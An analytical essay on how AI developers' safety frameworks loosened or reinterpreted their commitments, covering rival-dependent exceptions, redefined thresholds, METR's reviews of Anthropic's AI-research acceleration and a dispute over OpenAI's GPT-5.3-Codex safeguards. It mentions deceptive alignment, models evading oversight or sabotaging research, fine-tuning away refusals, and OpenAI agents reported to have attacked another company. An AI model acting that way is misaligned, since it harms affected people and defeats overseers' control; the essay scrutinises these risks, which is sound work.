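Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
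- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Requiring a company to be more protective than a careless rival does little by itself to limit risk. In the earlier example, the careful company could let its model help 50 attackers instead of 10 and still be more protective than the rival, whose model helps 60. If an attacker's chances of getting help from the two models are independent, the number who get help from at least one would rise from 64 to 80. The condition against meaningfully increasing overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI decides which increases are meaningful.

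Another passage lets rivals influence an ordinary release even when none of these conditions are met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how rivals protect their models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look adequate without OpenAI invoking the exception. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which outsiders can check for comparisons with other companies.

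In its change log, OpenAI wrote that it made the change to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". But the exception was new, because in 2023 OpenAI had compared its models with textbooks and search engines, not with rivals' safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Marcus goes too far, because the three conditions do restrict OpenAI, but the company has made its own safeguards depend partly on those of the least careful company with a comparable model.

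In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. Under the 2023 scale, a model graded medium could write as persuasively as a typical person. One graded high would match "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. One graded critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached medium. If a later model had reached high, the old rule would have blocked its release until safeguards lowered its grade.

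OpenAI said that the framework covered only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

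An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of weapons. Persuasion can also do good, as researchers found when conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to the old critical grade and rejected OpenAI's argument.

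OpenAI's definition of severe harm might justify dropping the lower grades of persuasion risk, but it is hard to see how it excludes the critical grade. In 2023 OpenAI had called a model at that level "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It could have kept only that grade, or moved persuasion, as it moved nuclear and radiological weapons, to its new list of research categories, which includes dangers it cannot yet measure rigorously. Removing persuasion altogether was a relaxation, because OpenAI could now release a model that the old text would have held back, and it offered no evidence that the risk had fallen. OpenAI did disclose the removal, explaining it in the framework and listing it in the change log.

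### Tests on fine-tuned models

A third change concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. An attacker could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals or make it better at a harmful task. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". In 2025 it promised to test a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, and to match its methods to the access attackers would have. It mentioned fine-tuning as an example of what it would do before releasing a model's weights.

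Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated. The word "quietly" is fair, because OpenAI said in the change log that it was providing "more detail" about its testing methods and did not mention that it had narrowed a requirement.

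Goldman and Kahn's article includes no reply from OpenAI to Adler, but the framework outlines one. A customer who can only send questions to a model cannot retrain it, so a test on a retrained version would exaggerate what that customer could do. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, it treats this as a change that may require a new assessment.

That reasoning works for customers, but thieves could fine-tune a model after stealing its weights. OpenAI's framework requires its stronger security controls only for models it has found to have High capability. A model that would reach High only after fine-tuning could therefore test below that threshold and go without the controls meant to prevent its theft. OpenAI could close this gap by fine-tuning any model that scores just below the threshold and testing it again.

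### Google DeepMind adds risks and keeps discretion

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to more dangers. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. That September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants. Google DeepMind still calls this threshold "exploratory", which shows that a company can track an ability before it knows exactly how to measure it.

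The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear below the main thresholds. One level covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out them significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, the company must assess the risk periodically, including the risk from important uses inside Google. For models that greatly accelerate AI research, it must find the remaining risk acceptable before high-risk internal use and before external release, while for misuse it must do so only before external release.

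*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement but its new governance section as thin. It also notes that v3.1 was the only version without a press release. Instead, Google DeepMind (2025) added a note about the new levels to its announcement of the previous version.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves release decisions to the company's own judgement. A release goes ahead "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". When assessing misuse risk, the company can take rivals' models into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google DeepMind writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

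Rivals can also affect how well Google DeepMind protects a model against theft. The company recommends a level of security for each threshold, but may accept less if its protections "match or exceed" those on similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends RAND's SL4, but adds that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

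Google DeepMind's conditions are looser than OpenAI's because it only has to match its rivals' security and doesn't promise to announce when it relies on the comparison. However, it doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards on models that automate AI research. That omission is sensible, because a model that undermines Google's control of its own systems is no less dangerous when another company has a similar one.

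### Meta removes the word "stop" but lowers its trigger

Meta (2025) attached an instruction to each of its three risk levels: "Stop development" for critical, "Do not release" for high and "Release" for moderate. Meta's 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed these to "Develop with Mitigations", "Deploy with mitigations" and "Deploy".

The new text keeps part of the duty to stop, since Meta will continue developing a critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But the table of risk levels requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which leaves more room for judgement. Meta also used to restrict access to a critical model to a small number of experts, but now promises only "heightened access controls". Both versions limit protection of a critical model's weights to what is "commercially practicable".

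The trigger became stricter, however. In 2025 a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, which Meta defined to mean that the attack would not happen without that particular model. The definition didn't mention competitors, but if a rival had released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer have been unique and the duty to stop would not have applied.

In 2026 Meta kept that test as one route to the critical level, but it now also counts a model as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to an attack or other threat, even if rivals have similar models. Meta also changed how it decides which catastrophes to cover. It now asks whether they were possible without general-purpose AI. Previously it asked whether they were possible with any existing tools, so each new generation of rival models could have made a danger look less new.

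Meta also tightened other rules. It added loss of control as a risk area, including models that disable their monitors or behave differently under test. It promised to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and give the authorities summaries "as appropriate". Under one published threshold, Meta provisionally rates a model high-risk if it solves at least 75 percent of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, and holds back that release until it has run harder tests. A published example for biology is less demanding. Meta would want a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test of dangerous questions, but only 40 percent when the questions use common methods of getting around safeguards.

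### Anthropic's three scenarios

In February 2026, Anthropic ended its general commitment to pause but kept three commitments that depend on its competitors. They appear in an appendix to its July 2026 policy. The first two apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer has a significant lead |
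| Rivals have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

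None of the three companies' policies requires a delay when several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. That may be the most likely situation in a close race.

Anthropic and OpenAI also treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI must keep its normal safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless, so they stay in place when it lacks information. Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it may have no duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to be sure which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

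Anthropic requires more of itself when it explains a decision. It must disclose in its Risk Reports when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the marginal risk is small. If it thinks the industry's risk is high and relies partly on an argument about marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

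### Three labs with different standards

An example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose labs A, B and C have comparable models and safety standards of 90, 80 and 40, where a higher number means a stricter standard. Each lab relaxes its standard as far as its rule allows, and no lab raises its own.

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception for rivals | 90 | 80 | 40 |
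| Each may drop to its lowest rival's level | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Each must stay 10 points stricter than its lowest rival | 50 | 50 | 40 |

If the labs only have to match their lowest rival, A and B can both fall to 40. If they must stay 10 points stricter, they can fall only to 50, because C remains their lowest rival. The margin helps, but A still loses 40 of its 90 points because of a lab it doesn't control. Google DeepMind's wording on security resembles the matching rule. OpenAI's exception resembles the rule with a margin, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the margin must be.

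The margin also depends on labs having accurate information about each other. Suppose C leaves the market, and A and B each underestimate the other's standard by 15 points. A thinks B's standard is 65 when it is 80, so A drops to 75, believing that this is still 10 points stricter. B then thinks A is at 60 and drops to 70. A thinks B is at 55 and drops to 65. The standards keep falling, although neither lab is careless and both think they are following the rule. With accurate information, neither would have lowered its standard. OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct is therefore at least as important as the margin.

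The same rule can also keep standards higher. If a law raised C's standard from 40 to 70, a lab with a 10-point margin could not go below 80. A could then drop only from 90 to 80, and B could not drop at all. So a legal minimum would restrain the least careful lab and also limit how far the others could lower their standards in response.

### Should a company's promises depend on its rivals?

The best argument for these clauses is that a developer that pauses alone may leave only careless developers building new models. Anthropic used this argument for ending its pause commitment. If A and B stop because they cannot yet protect their next models, C may build the only new ones, with a standard of 40. Anthropic adds that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about security. Expensive protection for A's model does less for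 the public if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from C. An openly stated exception may also be more honest than an absolute promise that a company would abandon under pressure.

However, outsiders cannot reliably verify the trigger. Companies keep many details of their safeguards secret, so an outsider who hears that C is careless may have no way to check. A also has an incentive to believe it, since C's carelessness would let A release its model sooner. OpenAI promises to share information showing that it remains more protective than its rival, but OpenAI may not know the most important facts about that rival's safeguards.

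Each exception can also justify the next. Suppose companies A, B and C all have models that would help the same 60 attackers. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would protect nobody, because the attackers would use another company's. Yet if all three withdrew their models, none of the 60 would get help. A company can use marginal risk to estimate what would happen if it acted alone, but not to judge whether the industry's combined risk is acceptable. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to oversee all the leading developers, probably through government regulation.

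The case for an exception is strongest when an attacker could easily switch to a rival's model, and weakest when the danger comes from a model acting inside the company. Even a reasonable exception should end when the reason for it ends. OpenAI's clause sets conditions for lowering safeguards but doesn't require the company to restore them if the careless rival improves.

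## Thresholds redefined as models approach them

A company can also loosen a criterion by redefining a threshold as one of its own models approaches it. The timing of such a change is informative because the new wording may determine whether the company can release that model on schedule. But flaws in a definition also tend to appear first when staff apply it to a real system. For example, they may not notice that "significant help" with weapons is ambiguous until they have to judge a particular model.

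Closeness in time is weak evidence by itself, since a company that often updates its policy and often releases models will sometimes do one just before the other. Suppose that it releases a major model every 60 days and that its policy updates fall on random dates. Each update has a chance of 8/60, or about 13 percent, of falling within the eight days before a release. Over eight updates, the chance that at least one does so is

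1 − (52/60)⁸ ≈ 68 percent.

A better timing test has two parts. The observer first applies the old and new wording of the threshold to the model nearest it. If the results differ, the company gained from the change. The observer then asks when someone could first have noticed the flaw that the company gave as its reason for the change. If only a strong model could have exposed the flaw, a late correction is natural. If the flaw was visible in the text from the start, the company needs to explain why it waited until a model was close to the threshold.

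### Insider theft and Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which defines which attackers it must stop from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. The new wording, in version 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against a skilled employee who stole the model for money, or a less skilled one working for a foreign government.

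Under the old wording, Anthropic would have needed protection against both before it released Opus 4, or stopgaps that gave the same assurance. It may already have had that protection, in which case the change made no practical difference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog, which discusses the threat but not whether the company's controls met the old standard.

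The company's argument covered two dangers. For automated research, it feared that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not depend on theft. For weapons, it feared that many people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards on many questions. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk.

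The weapons argument is the weaker of the two, because one thief could publish the weights and give everyone access. Having few potential thieves lowers the chance of a theft but not the damage from one. If 50 employees could steal the weights and each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent.

Jailbreaks may well be more common than that, but a company cannot recall published weights, though it can fix a jailbreak. Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to insiders in April 2026, extending its security standard for misuse to cover them.

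The timing also counts somewhat against Anthropic. Its reasons for the change did not depend on anything it had learned from testing Opus 4, and it could have given them 44 days earlier, when it published version 2.1 with the old exclusion. There may be an innocent explanation, that staff examined the standard closely only when they had to put it into force, but the company did not offer it. Anthropic did disclose the change on its website, which called it "a minor revision" but stated both the old and new scopes.

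### A new definition of novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its next full assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), came 80 days later and mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2.

The old wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new wording covers models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. With such a model, a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes, could design and deploy a weapon from start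 to finish without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, of whom there are only a few hundred. Anthropic compares the model with the best AI of 2023.

With this change, Anthropic lowered the amount of damage required, since a weapon comparable to COVID-19 now counts, but raised the amount of help required. A model would probably have crossed only the old threshold if it halved the time a skilled team needed to make something far worse than COVID-19 but left one step to a specialist. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. Models usually help with parts of a job before they can replace an expert, so the change may delay crossings more often than it speeds them up.

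However, the new definition is easier to test, because researchers could compare a team that uses the model with a team that has a specialist and only the AI tools of 2023. The earlier wording, "significantly", did not specify a comparison. Anthropic said in the changelog that the revision would better track the threat it was concerned about, and this reason is plausible. The company returned to the subject in a section of the August report.

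The company also had little to gain from a delay. If Mythos 5 had crossed the old threshold, the company would have had to widen its ASL-3-strength protections, advise policymakers and discuss the crossing in its Risk Report, none of which would have held up a release.

### Automated AI research before February 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other threshold. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically speed up progress.

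By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic was having trouble ruling out the lower level. It said the same about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic explained that a confident answer now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

*wunan's shortform* includes a forum discussion of an Anthropic system card. The models had come close to the maximum score on all the company's AI research tests, which made the tests less useful. Staff impressions were hard to interpret. The median estimate among heavy users was that the model had doubled their output, but one participant in the discussion suspected that these estimates were inflated. The same participant still thought the system card offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of AI research.

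Two weeks after the February admission, version 3.0 dropped the lower level. The 2025 policy had put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so that level would have become harder to avoid with each stronger model.

### Three definitions in five months

The remaining threshold changed twice between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's definitions had gone from simple to more detailed.

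| Version | Pace of AI progress that meets the threshold | Role of AI | Expected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | A model could bring this about | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, 2 April | Twice the pace expected without significant help from AI | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling | Could lead to even greater acceleration |
| 3.4, 8 July | Twice that pace, and twice the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI | As in version 3.1 | Seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

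Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean a doubling of either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it had meant progress in capabilities. If the staff estimates were right, Anthropic had already reached the threshold under the productivity reading. But the February text referred to compressing "AI progress", which fits the capabilities reading better.

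Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also added two provisions that could cause the threshold to be met sooner. The threshold would now also be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. And the company would act if it came to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so it did not have to wait until the faster progress appeared in finished models.

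### Why a doubled rate means 81-fold

Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds, because AI progress compounds. In a footnote, Anthropic gave the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, and the gains from two years multiply:

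9 × 9 = 81.

An 18-fold gain would be twice as large as the normal yearly gain, but it would represent only

log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3

years of normal progress.

The same example shows why doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which methods improve, while computing power still triples each year. The yearly gain is then 27-fold (3 × 3²), or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold (3 × 3³) without faster growth in computing power, methods would have to improve at three times their usual rate.

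### When progress stays level

The July revision settled what would happen if AI did much of the research but overall progress did not speed up. Let R be the actual or expected pace of progress, C the pace expected without significant help from AI, and H the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. By "sustained", Anthropic means over at least three generations of models. Under version 3.1, R had to reach 2C. Under version 3.4, the condition is

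R ≥ 2 × max(C, H).

Suppose H is 1 and growth in computing power then slows, so that C falls to 0.5, but AI makes up the difference and keeps R at 1. This would have satisfied the comparison in version 3.1, because AI doubled the pace from 0.5 to 1. It does not satisfy the comparison in version 3.4, which would require R to reach 2.

Anthropic said in the changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case, however much AI had contributed. If other factors kept slowing progress, the trend might stay level. The company wanted to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and acknowledged that this had been hard to define.

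Any pace that satisfies the new comparison also satisfies the old one, and "seems likely" is a stricter test than "could". The July revision could therefore delay a crossing on grounds of pace, but not hasten one. It was a smaller change from the February text, which had also used a past pace as its baseline. An unchanged pace of progress would have satisfied the comparison only under the wording in force for the 97 days from 2 April to 8 July.

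The reasoning suits a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. It is less convincing for the safeguards attached to that threshold, because some of them are meant to catch sabotage by AI systems. In the example, AI accounts for half of the company's progress, so it has many opportunities for sabotage even though the overall pace is steady. Anthropic could have added a second, lower threshold to address this. It notes in the policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, but it does not include one.

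The nearest models were those Anthropic was using on 15 July, the cut-off date for its August report and one week after the new wording took effect. Readers could see the ambiguity about level progress in the April text without testing any model. But Anthropic had written that text only three months before the change, and it said the question had come up in discussion, so it did not leave a known flaw in place for years.

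### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence about this threshold twice. In May 2026, METR concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report depended heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

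METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's objection about partial automation was well founded, because version 3.0 had already defined the threshold to include models that could "dramatically accelerate" research without fully automating it.

In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in the rating than before. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also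 wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the footnote's example, that would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far too small to measure. METR therefore thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

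On the same day in November, METR published a broader estimate of Anthropic's pace, although Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

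The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. The difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

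METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stresses that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even an exact doubling would not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the wording leaves the baseline unclear. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, so the pace would have been 1.2 without AI. If Anthropic's phrase "the rate we'd expect" without AI means 1.2, the threshold is 2.4 and the company has not reached it. If it means the old pace of 1, the threshold is 2 and the company has reached it. The second reading fits better with another part of the definition, which also requires Anthropic to find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains much of the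 doubling. That condition would add little if the baseline already allowed for growth in staff and computing power.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official finding, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her and notes that the estimates had risen over the autumn. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A later system card put it at about 1.7, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included recent models that Anthropic had kept internal.

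### The declaration of 10 November

In a document for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a description of its business and risks with the American securities regulator. Zinner compared three versions of that filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened in the past and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

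Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on anything its current models had shown. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Two days after the filing, he found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

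The words "or expect" made this declaration possible. They are useful because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### What meeting the threshold requires

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's plans for automated research but does not by itself require the company to pause. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also aims for its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established reward programme for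 outside testers combined.

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one or the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that "crosses the threshold". Anthropic named no such model in its November declaration, so on a literal reading the declaration does not yet make a review compulsory. Anthropic had, however, already given METR access to the August report.

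The commitments to delay, by contrast, apply when Anthropic has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one, so a declaration based on future models may be enough to trigger them. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had the required evidence about its rivals. Separately, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly.

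### Did the revisions delay the declaration?

The case that they did rests mainly on the July revision. Anthropic raised the threshold one week before the cut-off date for a report in which it had to discuss whether its models had crossed it. Its private estimate was so close to two that a small change in the definition could have decided whether the threshold was met. METR still thought a crossing by that date was plausible. If Anthropic had declared the threshold met as of 15 July, the declaration would have come 118 days earlier.

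METR's figures weaken that case. The July revision excluded the situation in which AI contributes a great deal but overall progress stays level. METR's central estimate was that the pace had about doubled, so Anthropic was no longer in that situation. The added comparison with past progress would matter only if Anthropic had once progressed faster with little help from AI than it could now without that help. METR guessed that factors other than AI had also sped up progress since 2025, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

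Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it was not trying to delay the declaration. It kept the words "or expect" in July and explained the new exclusion in its changelog. It then used its own forecasts to declare the threshold met, while most researchers who had studied the July models still leaned towards "not crossed". It had less reason to avoid declaring a crossing than under the old policy, because the declaration did not automatically stop its work. Its chief executive had also warned publicly in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

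The February rewrite probably delayed a formal finding by more. If Anthropic had kept the lower threshold, it would have had to keep ruling out a level of ability that it already found hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models followed within months. The public lost an earlier formal warning, but less information than the missing declaration might suggest, because Anthropic continued to publish much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

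Anthropic could largely settle the question about July by assessing the models it had on 15 July under both the April and July definitions and publishing the results. The revision delayed the declaration if those models met only the April definition, but not if they met neither.

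## When the text stays the same but the practice changes

A company can loosen a criterion without editing its framework, so comparing versions of the text won't reveal the change. The company can interpret an unclear clause leniently, test a model less thoroughly or later than it promised, or claim to have a safeguard running when it doesn't.

To catch this, an observer has to compare each promise with what the company did. The best place to find lenient readings is in system cards, where companies explain why a model qualified for release. Observers can spot late testing by comparing release dates with the dates of published evaluations. A safeguard that isn't running is the hardest problem to detect, because the company itself may believe it is running. Outsiders usually learn about it from incident reports, staff accounts or lawsuits.

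### One line in OpenAI's table

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, depended on one line in a table. In 2025, OpenAI promised to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of models with that rating, meaning heavy use inside the company. In the next column, it warned that a model able to get around its internal controls might undermine all its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

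Within days of the release in February 2026, The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Such a failure would also have breached SB 53, the Californian law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The group added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of completing tasks alone.

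OpenAI argued in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the clause was ambiguous and meant only for models with long-range autonomy. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the problem and would clarify the clause in future versions. It told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

The framework partly supports this reading, because the danger OpenAI described does depend on autonomy. But the requirement itself isn't conditional on autonomy, and the reason for a rule doesn't limit when the rule applies. A speed limit outside a school exists to protect children, yet it applies during the holidays too unless the sign says otherwise. OpenAI's reading also makes the clause largely redundant, because elsewhere in the framework OpenAI already planned to require a report on misalignment safeguards for models that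 combined long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, yet it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. The evidence it did have was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had also asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, the safeguards might have been compulsory even on its own reading.

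The reading mattered because OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. The clause did not cover public release, so OpenAI could have released the model and restricted its use inside the company until the safeguards were ready. Instead, it announced in the introduction to the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and mentioned the exception only in a note much further on, so a reader who stopped at the introduction would have thought every safeguard was in place.

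Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. This criticism is stronger than the one about grammar because it holds even if the clause was ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI models that had worked alone for days attacked another company. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question shows that OpenAI's exception could cover only a short period, though it doesn't settle whether the February model had that ability. California sued OpenAI in November over attacks by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*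 (2026), which announced the suit, accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

OpenAI has since designated a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53. Anyone making the same complaint today would first have to show that the disputed clause still has legal force.

### Testing less, or later

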